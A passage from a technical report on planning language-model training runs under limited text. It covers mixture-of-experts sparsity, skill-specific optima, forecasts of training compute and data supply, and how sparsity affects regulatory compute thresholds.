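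Repetition hurt the models' factual recall more. After fine-tuning, the best 7-billion-parameter MoE scored 32.9% on MMLU when trained on fresh text and 24.6% when trained on repeated text. A dense model with about twice the compute and twice the text scored 31.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter models, more than two passes over the same text consistently led to higher loss than fresh text did. An MoE can therefore have a lower average loss than a dense model with equal resources and still recall fewer facts.

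These results suggest that experts help in a mild shortage and can hurt in a severe one. The experiments are small, and it is unknown how many passes over the data a model with a trillion total parameters could make before experts start to hurt. If total parameters drive overfitting, the number could be far below 32.

Wu and colleagues got different results with another kind of sparsity. They set individual weights to zero and regularly changed which ones, so that training updated a shifting part of a larger network. At 50% sparsity, R* rose from 4.4 to 6.9, and the lowest loss came at 45% to 50%. With 1.3 billion unique tokens and about 10^20 FLOP, the best plan was 8 passes over the data with 2 billion parameters for a dense model, and 12 passes with 1 billion active parameters for a sparse one. However, current chips gain little speed from scattered zeros, so the saving in FLOP may not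 shorten training.

A developer with compute to spare can also train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions, a method called ensembling. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found no MoE model that used a fixed text better than an ensemble did, though it did not tune dropout. Serving an ensemble takes several times the compute of serving one member, because every member processes every token.

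### Planning a run with limited text

1. Measure the shortage. Calculate the best number of tokens for the budget and divide it by the unique tokens available. In the 10^24 FLOP example, the answer is 3.5.

2. Look for more text before repeating what there is. Loosen strict filters and add related material. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code was worth a doubling of the text, even on tests of ordinary language.

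3. Divide the remaining shortage between model size and passes. Two passes with a 167-billion-parameter model are a reasonable starting point in the example, since the laws disagree about whether one, two or three is best. Run small tests that keep the same number of unique tokens per parameter, because that ratio largely determines the overfitting.

4. Retune weight decay and dropout for the planned number of passes. The usual values suit a single pass.

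5. Choose the number of experts after the number of passes. At two or three passes, experts should still lower the loss. At ten or more, compare a design with fewer experts and try stronger dropout on both.

6. Use paraphrases mainly for small models, and include the compute for writing them in the budget.

7. Set the share of each scarce subject from its number of passes. For 10 billion tokens of medical text in a run of 1.5 trillion, 15 passes means a share of 10%. Try half and double that share at a small scale.

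8. Keep some text from every subject out of training and track the loss on it separately. If it starts to rise for one subject, lower that subject's share for the rest of the run.

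## When the goal is a skill and not average loss

Scaling laws usually predict the loss averaged over a broad sample of text, but people use models for narrower tasks, such as recalling a fact, solving a mathematics problem or writing a program. The split of compute between model size and training tokens that gives the lowest average loss may not be best for any of these tasks.

### Why the optimum can move

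Suppose each skill follows the standard law with its own A and B but the same exponents. The A and B of the average loss are then averages over the skills, weighted by each skill's share of the test text. The best ratio of tokens to parameters for the average loss lies between those for the separate skills, and a skill that makes up 2% of the text hardly affects it. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a skill with an average B and an A 20% above average has a 40% lower best ratio than the average loss does, which means 29% more parameters at the same compute.

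Test scores also differ from loss because an answer can depend on many steps. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 97% raises the share of eight-step problems it solves from 66% to 78%. The tokens that decide those steps are a tiny part of ordinary text, so the average loss may barely change.

### Knowledge and code in dense models

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues found in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) that questions about facts favor a larger model and code favors more training tokens. They trained dense models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. About 58% of the training text was rich in facts and 20% was code. They measured the loss on the correct answers in 19 test sets of quiz questions and programming tasks, instead of the average loss. They formed their hypotheses on about half of the test sets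 and confirmed them on the rest.

At a given budget, the best model size for knowledge was larger than the best size for average loss according to Meta's law for Llama 3, especially when the budget was small. The best size for code was smaller. The gap between knowledge and code is firmer evidence than the difference between either skill and average loss, because the results for both skills come from the same runs, while Meta fitted its law to different data.

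The team then varied the training mix at the smallest budget, training 16 models on each mix. Code ranged from 11% to over 80% of the text, and factual documents from 22% to 85%. Raising a skill's share of the text lowered the loss on that skill and raised the best model size for it. This fits the standard law, in which a lower B calls for a larger model. Even with equal shares of relevant text, the best model size was larger for knowledge than for code. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress.

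Adding code to the training mix also lowered the loss on code by more than moving up to the next compute budget did.

The best size also depended on the text used to measure average loss. The team tried two collections of web pages and one of code:

| Difference in best model size between test texts | Where it appeared | Compute wasted by choosing the wrong size |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 50% | Smallest budget, some mixes | 5% to 6% |
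| Over 30% | Smallest budget, standard mix | 2% |
| Over 10% | Three largest budgets | 0.3% |

The last column uses the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, so it assumes that a skill's curve is as flat as the curve for average loss. Roberts and colleagues suspect that test accuracy curves may be steeper at large budgets, but they did not test this.

### Reasoning in mixture-of-experts models

Idle experts give the two kinds of skill more room to diverge. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained families of 16-layer models on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. Each token used 2, 4, 8 or 16 experts. The parameter counts below follow from the published dimensions and leave out embeddings:

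| Width | Experts per layer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts needed for 20 tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 to 256 | 0.2 to 6.5 billion | 0.07 to 0.4 billion | About 250 |
| 1,024 | 8 to 256 | 0.9 to 26 billion | 0.3 to 1.7 billion | About 60 |
| 2,048 | 8 to 128 | 3.5 to 52 billion | 1.1 to 6.7 billion | About 15 |

Adding experts steadily lowered the training loss and raised scores on HellaSwag and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. But on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and GSM-Plus, a larger set of variations on them, scores rose and then fell as total parameters grew, peaking near 20 tokens per total parameter.

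Every model in these families trained on the same number of tokens, so a ratio of 20 tokens per total parameter always means 6.25 billion total parameters. The experiments therefore cannot distinguish a best ratio from a best size. Either one would explain why the best sparsity for mathematics fell as active parameters grew, because wider models need fewer experts to reach that total. A model with a width of 512 needs about 250 experts, while one with a width of 2,048 needs 15.

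Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better at mathematics. Because the number of tokens was fixed, these models also used more compute. At a width of 2,048, using 16 experts instead of 2 takes about six times as many FLOP. The result shows that active compute has benefits that the training loss doesn't reflect. It doesn't show that a developer with a fixed budget should use it for more active parameters instead of more tokens.

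One extra run varied the number of tokens, for a model with a width of 2,048 that used 2 of its 16 experts:

| Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 19 | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion | About 150 | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

The kind of training tokens matters at least as much as their number. Training on eight times as much text nearly doubled the recall score but raised the mathematics scores only a little, even though Nakamura and colleagues describe reasoning as the skill that needs more data. They explain that the extra text was mostly ordinary web pages. The share of mathematics fell from about 26% to 7%, so the longer run contained only about twice as much of it.

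### Reinforcement learning and extra attempts

Further training and more computation at answering time raised scores but did not remove the decline in very sparse models. When each model wrote 128 answers to every GSM8K problem and submitted the most common one, accuracy still rose and then fell as total parameters grew. The same happened after 105 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Using more experts per token only at answering time did not help either.

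There were exceptions. As the number of attempts grew, the decline shrank in models that used 8 experts per token and worsened in those that used 2. When the team removed GSM8K problems and close imitations of them from the training text, the pattern held before reinforcement learning but changed somewhat after it.

The same shift toward denser models appeared on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, after training on a mix of Python code and web text. Training went through the Python text four times, and Jha and colleagues found that four passes are enough to clearly hurt MoE models, so repetition may account for part of the result. The mathematics experiments do not have this problem.

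### Equal loss and equal compute

Abnar and colleagues, whose pretraining results favored sparse models, also tested their models on other tasks, with a few solved examples in each prompt. For common sense, language understanding and world knowledge, loss predicted the error rate regardless of sparsity. On reading comprehension, sparser models did slightly worse than denser ones with the same loss. They suggest that sparse models put too little computation into each token of the passage.

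Comparing the models at equal loss favors the dense one, because the sparse model reached that loss with less compute. With equal compute, the sparse model would have lower loss, which could make up for a small disadvantage in reading.

Longer answers may also help. Abnar and colleagues tested several existing dense models and one MoE on GSM8K, using examples of different lengths to control how much working each model wrote. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of words. The gain per word was larger for the MoE than for a dense model with the same number of active parameters, though a single MoE is weak evidence.

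Li and colleagues tested several skills on their fine-tuned models with 7 billion total parameters. The best MoE, with 20% of its weights active, used about half the compute of the dense model:

| Test | Dense, 5.45 × 10^21 FLOP | MoE, 2.86 × 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13.3% | 15.5% |
| GAOKAO-Math24 (mathematics) | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 32.3% | 35.1% |
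| HumanEval (code) | 22.6% | 21.3% |

The difference on HumanEval means little, because the test has only 164 problems and each score is uncertain by about 3 percentage points. The other results suggest that a moderately sparse model does not necessarily reason worse.

MoE models with less than 20% of their weights active still did worse at mathematics than the other models after fine-tuning. They had trained on more tokens, in some cases over 70 per total parameter, so the gap could come from too few active parameters but not from too few tokens.

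### What the large sparse models suggest

The strongest open models are much sparser than this. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 94 open models, of which 74 use less than 10% of their weights on each token. Every listed model with more than 500 billion total parameters uses 10% or less. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 3.7%, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 uses 5.4%.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 3.1% of its parameters for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model's highest thinking setting did better on standard reasoning tests than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, though DeepSeek put it three to six months behind the best closed models of the time. A very large model with high sparsity can therefore reason well after extensive reinforcement learning.

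This does not contradict a best ratio near 20 tokens per total parameter, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 21, DeepSeek-V3 on 22 and Kimi K2 on 16. The large models show that 6 billion total parameters is not the best size at every scale. But nobody has published a denser model trained with the same compute and text as one of these, so a denser design might have reasoned even better.

DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, gives a partial comparison. It has about a sixth of V4-Pro's total parameters and a quarter of its active ones, and it trained on nearly the same number of tokens. DeepSeek reports that Flash knows fewer facts, reasons comparably when it has a larger thinking budget, and falls behind on the hardest agent tasks, which require long sequences of actions.

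The knowledge gap is consistent with the smaller studies. The reasoning result favors extra computation more than Nakamura and colleagues' vote over 128 answers did. A vote helps only if the correct answer is already the most common one, whereas a longer chain of reasoning can reach answers that short attempts miss. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was also far more extensive than 105 steps on school mathematics.

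### Planning for a skill

A planner should choose the target measure first, then check whether its best split between parameters and tokens lies within the flat region around the optimum for average loss. For a dense model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that optimum is 96 billion parameters. If small runs show that the target skill does best with a model 30% larger, the planner can choose 125 billion parameters and waste only about 2% of the compute, measured by average loss. If the skill does best with a model 50% larger, 118 billion parameters is a compromise that wastes about 1.4% by either measure, provided the skill's curve is equally flat.

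For an MoE, average loss gives little guidance on total size, because the predicted loss keeps falling as idle experts are added. The planner can use 20 tokens per total parameter as a starting point for reasoning. Putting D = 20 × N_tot into the compute formula gives

N_act × N_tot = C/120

At 10^24 FLOP, these designs all satisfy it:

| Active share | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens |
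|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (dense) | 91 billion | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| 12% | 264 billion | 32 billion | 5.3 trillion |
| 5% | 408 billion | 20 billion | 8.2 trillion |
| 3% | 527 billion | 16 billion | 10.5 trillion |

By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' law gave a model with a trillion total parameters about 3.3 trillion tokens at this budget, or 3.3 per total parameter. That is far outside the range that did best for reasoning, though it might suit a model meant mainly for recall. The ratio of 20 is an extrapolation from models with at most 6.7 billion active parameters, and it gives no way to choose among the rows, so the planner has to train two or three of these designs at a smaller scale, with equal compute, and compare them on the target skill.

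Small models answer few hard questions correctly, so their test scores are noisy. Roberts and colleagues used the loss on the correct answers, which is steadier, but the planner should also check accuracy after some reinforcement learning.

Developers can also favor a skill by changing the training mix, even late in a run. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a dense model and an MoE that each trained on about 6.3 trillion tokens of broad text, then on 4.2 trillion with more mathematics and code. If a new mix improves the target skill, the planner should measure the best model size again on that mix, since Roberts and colleagues found that the best size increases with more text on the skill.

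## Forecasting the size of future training runs

An outsider can use the same formulas to estimate the size of a model that nobody has trained yet. The compute budget then comes from a forecast of hardware, and the ratio of tokens to parameters from published experiments. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Estimate how many chips the developer will have for one run and how long the run will last.
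2. Multiply chips, time, peak speed and utilization to get the deliverable compute.
3. Subtract the compute for experiments and reinforcement learning. The remainder is C, the budget for pre-training.
4. Choose r, the ratio of tokens to active parameters.
5. Solve for size and tokens: N_act = √(C/(6r)) and D = √(rC/6).
6. Compare D with the supply of text.
7. Multiply N_act by the expected number of total parameters per active one, and compare the result with the memory of the machines that will serve the model.

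If the run needs more text than exists, the forecaster lowers r and solves again. If the model does not fit in memory, the forecaster assumes a less sparse design.

### Hardware and run length

The quickest way to forecast is to extend the trend in past runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures as of November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The largest run it lists is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Two and a half years of fivefold growth would lead to 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP in January 2028, and the range of growth rates gives 1.6 to 4.4 × 10^28.

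A forecast from hardware gives less. Epoch AI measures data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips with the same peak speed. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the largest planned site is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses 100 days as the length of the largest recent runs and 20% to 60% as the range for utilization. An H100 has a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 30% utilization the whole of Hyperion would deliver

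3.7 million × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.30 × 8.64 million seconds = 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is a third of the figure from the trend. To reach that figure, the run would have to last almost ten months, be spread over several sites, or use a faster arithmetic format.

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier models has grown by 1.4 times a year since 2020. Multiplied by the growth in the largest site, 3.3 times a year, this gives 4.6, close to the observed growth in training compute of five times a year. But run length cannot grow for much longer, because chips and algorithms keep improving, and beyond a certain length a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run with better ones. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025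 to September 2029. After that, the same growth in chips would raise training compute by about 3.3 times a year.

Chip supply grows more slowly still, with the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rising 2.5 times a year. The leading laboratories have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they keep growing 33% faster than the world total, they will reach about 80% within five years and will then have to slow to the industry's pace.

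The architecture also affects how much hardware a run needs. At 30% utilization, a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs about 390,000 H100-equivalents. At the 12.4% utilization that Sarkar and colleagues predicted for their best sparse design, it needs about 940,000.

### What a laboratory leaves for pre-training

Laboratories use most of their chips for work other than large training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and the other half for research and development.

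Final training runs are a small part of the research half. Denain and Wu estimate their share of research compute spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

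If OpenAI uses half of its end-of-2025 fleet for research and 9.6% to 22.6% of that half for final runs, those runs total 0.8 to 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 30% utilization. If the fleet grows fourfold during the year, as Epoch AI expects for 2026, the range rises to 1.7 to 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP. This has to cover every model released in the year, including reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, a model with a 10^27 FLOP pre-training run needs 2 × 10^27 FLOP in total. A pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP is therefore about the largest that a leading laboratory could fit into 2026 without changing how it allocates its compute.

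Laboratories can also choose smaller training runs than their hardware allows. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a large pre-training run. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A forecast based only on hardware is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

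### Size and tokens at 10^27 FLOP

The usual ratio for dense models is 20 tokens per parameter. For mixture-of-experts models, Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of scaling, suggested 120 tokens per active parameter when about one parameter in eight is active and 240 when about one in 30 is. With C at 10^27, C/6 is 1.67 × 10^26, and the formulas give:

| Design | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens |
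|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 2.9 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |
| MoE, 1 in 8 active | 120 | 1.2 trillion | 9.4 trillion | 141 trillion |
| MoE, 1 in 30 active | 240 | 0.83 trillion | 25 trillion | 200 trillion |

For a fixed amount of training compute, the number of tokens needed grows as the square root of the ratio of tokens to active parameters. Doubling the ratio raises the number of tokens by 41% and lowers the number of active parameters by 29%. Raising the ratio from 20 to 240, a factor of 12, requires 3.5 times as many tokens.

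All three rows assume that the ratio stays constant as compute grows, but the published laws differ on whether it does. The next table starts from the same ratios at 10^21 FLOP, near the top of the range that the experiments covered, and the ratios then fall as compute grows to 10^27 FLOP. The dense model uses the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. For the MoE models, the slow fall comes from the rules of Tian and colleagues, and the fast falls come from the joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues with 8 and 32 experts.

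| Design | Ratio at 10^21 | Fall per tenfold compute | Ratio at 10^27 | Active parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 6% | 14 | 3.4 trillion | 49 trillion |
| MoE, 1 in 8 active | 120 | 4% | 94 | 1.3 trillion | 125 trillion |
| MoE, 1 in 8 active | 120 | 31% | 12 | 3.7 trillion | 45 trillion |
| MoE, 1 in 30 active | 240 | 4% | 188 | 0.94 trillion | 177 trillion |
| MoE, 1 in 30 active | 240 | 45% | 6.7 | 5.0 trillion | 33 trillion |

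A slow fall makes little difference. Under the fast falls, the sparse models need less text than the dense one, which is implausible. Extrapolating the joint law beyond its data produces the same reversal. A forecaster can treat the fast-fall rows as a lower limit on tokens.

For the sparsest design, better information about how the ratio changes would help more than a better estimate of the compute budget. Choosing between a constant ratio and one that falls quickly changes the number of tokens by a factor of six, while a threefold error in the compute budget changes it by a factor of 1.7.

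### Text and memory

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. This figure already accounts for text quality and the value of repeated passes, so multiplying it by a number of passes would count repetition twice. They expected language models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, which Epoch AI gives as an 80% interval. The range combines a forecast based on the historical growth of datasets with one based on projected training compute.

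Setting D to 300 trillion in the formula gives the budget at which the text runs out:

C = 6 × (300 trillion)²/r = 5.4 × 10^29/r

Reaching the limit takes 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP for the dense model at 20 tokens per parameter, 4.5 × 10^27 at 120, and 2.3 × 10^27 for the sparsest design at 240. The sparsest design therefore needs one-twelfth of the dense model's compute. It reaches the limit 1.5 years earlier if compute budgets grow fivefold each year, and 2.7 years earlier if they grow 2.5 times a year.

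The 10^27 run passes this test in all three designs, though the sparsest would use two-thirds of the stock. No developer is likely to collect that much, because the estimate covers all usable public text. But the estimate excludes the private text, images and video that developers also have.

Past the limit, D stays at its maximum. If all the extra compute goes to active parameters, N_act is C/(6D), and the ratio of tokens to active parameters falls in inverse proportion to compute. With 10^28 FLOP and 300 trillion effective tokens, a developer would train 5.6 trillion active parameters at 54 tokens each, regardless of the optimal ratio under the scaling law.

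Memory is a tighter constraint for the sparsest design. A rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips has about 13 TB of memory. At one byte per weight, the model with 9.4 trillion parameters fits in one rack and leaves nearly 4 TB for the key-value cache. The model with 25 trillion parameters needs two racks for its weights alone. At half a byte per weight, its weights would fit in one rack but leave almost no room for a cache. A forecaster who expects the model to give fast replies at a low price should prefer the design with one parameter in eight active, unless the developer will have larger machines by the time it releases the model.

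### Nesov's argument about the data limit

Nesov argues that MoE models will run into the limit of natural text sooner than forecasters who assume 20 tokens per parameter expect. He starts with hardware, estimating that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in 2026, enough to pre-train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A $140 billion system in 2028 could pre-train one with 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Staying on the trend until 2030 would require a $770 billion system, which he thought investors would not fund unless AI had become far more capable by then. Without it, training compute would grow 1.4 times a year from better chips alone, down from 3.55 times, and another 2,000-fold increase like the one between 2022 and 2028 would take until about 2050.

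The token demand follows from a ratio in two parts. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives about 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov read from the curves of Abnar and colleagues that a model using one expert in eight needs three times as many tokens per active parameter, and a model using one in 32 needs six times as many. This gives his ratios of 120 and 240, and the following demand:

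| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens at 120 per active parameter | Tokens at 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 × 10^27 | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 2028 to 2029 | 5 × 10^28 | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Nesov compared this with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which held about 240 trillion unfiltered tokens before 2023. The largest pre-training sets that developers had disclosed were 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would supply half of what the sparser 2026 run needs. The later run would need 14 passes over even 100 trillion tokens. He expected developers to use the compute for other things, such as training on video.

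The ratio is the weakest part of Nesov's calculation. The dense ratio of 40 depends on how Meta fitted its experiments. When Czech and colleagues refitted the same runs with the whole loss surface, the best token count fell by a factor of 1.6, which lowers the ratio to about 16. The sparsity factor of six was read from curves measured at 10^21 FLOP or less, and the formula that Abnar and colleagues fitted to their own models gives only 2.7 with one expert in 32 active at 10^20 FLOP. Changing only the dense ratio from 40 to 16 reduces the 2026 demand from 400 trillion tokens to 250 trillion. Changing only the sparsity factor from 6 to 2.7 reduces it to 270 trillion, and changing both reduces it to 170 trillion. Sparse models would still reach the limit sooner than dense ones, but by less than Nesov calculated.

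He also assumed that developers train at the compute optimum, though most published MoE runs do not, and that reinforcement learning would not come to use most of the compute. He said he was unsure of the second assumption because nobody had publicly shown that reinforcement learning kept producing gains beyond a modest amount of training. He expected an answer by 2028.

One reader of the essay suggested that datasets of tens of trillions of tokens already repeat themselves in effect, because twenty explanations of the same equation teach little more than ten. Extra passes over such a dataset would then help less than in the published experiments, which used under a trillion tokens. Nesov replied that the scaling laws already include these diminishing returns. Qin and colleagues later found that the value of repetition falls as models and datasets grow, which gives some support to the reader's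 view. Another reader noted that the usual scaling laws assume a fixed mix of text, whereas a developer short of data has to add worse text as the dataset grows. The shortage would then affect training earlier than a raw token count suggests.

In another reply, one reader estimated that compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year after the boom, with chip production growing 1.3-fold and chips getting 1.2-fold better. Another reader expected progress to slow visibly only in 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use new hardware. Falling chip prices would also help, but Nesov calculated that removing all of NVIDIA's profit margin would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

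Epoch AI took a different view in a report on compute thresholds published the same month. It judged that the stock of text was unlikely to limit scaling before 2030, partly because developers would probably get better at training on AI-generated text. It expected shortages of power and chips to matter more.

### What has happened since May 2025

The hardware forecast for 2026 has held up well. Epoch AI's schedule put Abilene at about a million H100-equivalents by November 2026, which matches Nesov's 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips. The system he forecast for 2028 looks too large. At 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP per second, it would have four times the peak speed of Hyperion, the largest planned site. If Hyperion ran at 40% utilization for three and a half months, as Nesov assumes, it could use about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP to pre-train a model. At a ratio of 240, that model would need about 730 trillion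 tokens, which is still more than twice the estimated stock of text.

Spending on computing has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its recent findings, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending is growing fourfold each year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. But Epoch AI's conclusion about future growth is close to Nesov's. Total investment in AI hardware is approaching $1 trillion a year, and once the leading laboratories are using all the available chips, fourfold growth would require that investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

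Sparse designs have spread as Nesov assumed, and nearly all the largest open models now use less than 10% of their weights on each token, but published token counts have not grown. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Alibaba and Meta had reported a year earlier. Good text may be hard to find beyond that amount, or open developers may simply lack the compute to use more. The laboratories with the largest budgets do not publish their token counts, so nobody outside them knows whether any run has reached a limit on good text.

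The doubt about reinforcement learning now looks less serious. On Epoch AI's combined index of model capabilities, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If pre-training runs short of text, a laboratory can use more compute on training that needs little new text, so total training compute can keep growing while the pre-training budget in step 3 levels off.

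### Why published runs use so many tokens

The five largest MoE runs with a published token count used 248 to 673 tokens per active parameter. All five ratios are above the highest of these fitted or assumed optima, Nesov's 240, and far above the others. Extrapolated to 10^24 FLOP, the joint law gives 3.4 tokens per active parameter for a model with 32 experts, and the formulas of Wan and colleagues give at least 25.

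Serving cost is the most likely reason. According to Epoch AI, demand after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 led developers to train smaller models on more tokens. Meta, for example, kept the size at 70 billion parameters between Llama 2 and Llama 3 and used the extra compute to train on more tokens. Epoch AI's researchers also found in May 2026 that demand for generated tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

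The serving condition from the earlier derivation shows how much later use would justify the published ratios. The term D_serve/(3D) is the compute for serving divided by the compute for pre-training. Calling it x, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters rises by a factor of

(1 + x)^(2/(α+β))

With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the power is 2.8, so the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters is very sensitive to how much compute serving takes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 673 tokens per active parameter. If the best ratio without any serving were 240, serving would need to take 44% as much compute as pre-training for 673 to be best, or about 44 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime. If the best ratio without serving were 20, serving would need to take 2.5 times as much compute as pre-training. Either load is plausible for a widely used model. The constants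 come from dense models, so these figures are only a guide.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect, since its compute also grows with the active parameters. A developer planning a long reinforcement learning stage can add that stage's compute to x, and will choose a smaller active size even if few people will use the model.

A memory limit explains the total size of these models better than their active size. At 10^24 FLOP and with 640 GB of serving memory, the joint law gave 16 experts, or about 9% of weights active. The five published models have 3% to 6% active, so if memory were the only limit, their developers would have used more active weights and fewer tokens.

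The developers may also be following unpublished scaling laws that recommend more tokens than the published ones. No public fit includes MoE runs near 10^24 FLOP, and a laboratory that trains such models has better evidence than outsiders. Or the developers may be keeping close to 20 tokens per total parameter, the ratio that gave the best results on mathematics in the experiments of Nakamura and colleagues.

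A forecaster should not assume these ratios will hold at larger compute budgets. At 10^27 FLOP, a training run with 250 to 670 tokens per active parameter would need 200 to 330 trillion tokens, which is about the whole stock of public text. As budgets grow, either the ratio will fall or developers will add repeated and synthetic text.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10^26. Both thresholds rely on compute being a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. Sparsity weakens the link between compute and capability, because an MoE model reaches the same loss with less compute than a dense model.

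Published estimates of the compute saved by MoE at high sparsity range from about threefold to eightfold. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, took at least 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. An MoE model with a fourfold to sixfold saving would match its loss with 6 to 10 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. At the current growth rate of five times a year, a sixfold saving equals about thirteen months of growth in compute. Most of this saving comes only once, with the switch to MoE, but other improvements in training methods add to it every year. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year.

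The counting method can also determine whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold. By the shortcut, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, 3% below the European threshold. A full count would probably put the model above it, because the shortcut leaves out part of the compute for attention and everything after pre-training. Multiplying by total instead of active parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the Californian threshold as well.

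Epoch AI has projected how many models will cross the higher thresholds. It forecasts the compute of the largest run in each year from investment, chip prices and run length, then spreads the other models below it in the pattern seen since 2010. The three scenarios differ in investment, in the number of models and in how many come close to the largest run:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
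|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, in February 2025. The projections include only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many users, and they count a base model and its later versions once. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it are one entry. A regulator that counts each released version separately would have more models to supervise. For thresholds far below the frontier, the true number of models could be more than four times the projected number.

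Because these projections start from investment, they would not change if every developer used the savings from sparsity to build a better model with the same budget, but they would be too high if developers spent less instead. In the median scenario, the first models above 10^27 FLOP follow those above 10^26 by about a year. If every developer near the 10^26 line cut its compute sixfold, the counts there would lag by a little less than a year, and 2028 would have closer to 30 models above the line than the projected 80. The models that fell below the line would be as capable as those that Epoch AI's projection includes, but the law would not cover them.

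Epoch AI suggests that regulators weigh fixed compute thresholds against ones that move over time. Raising a threshold keeps the number of models manageable, but it also exempts sparse models that match dense models above the old threshold. Regulators could address this by converting each model's compute into the compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss. They would have to agree on how much compute sparsity saves, and published estimates still differ by more than a factor of two.
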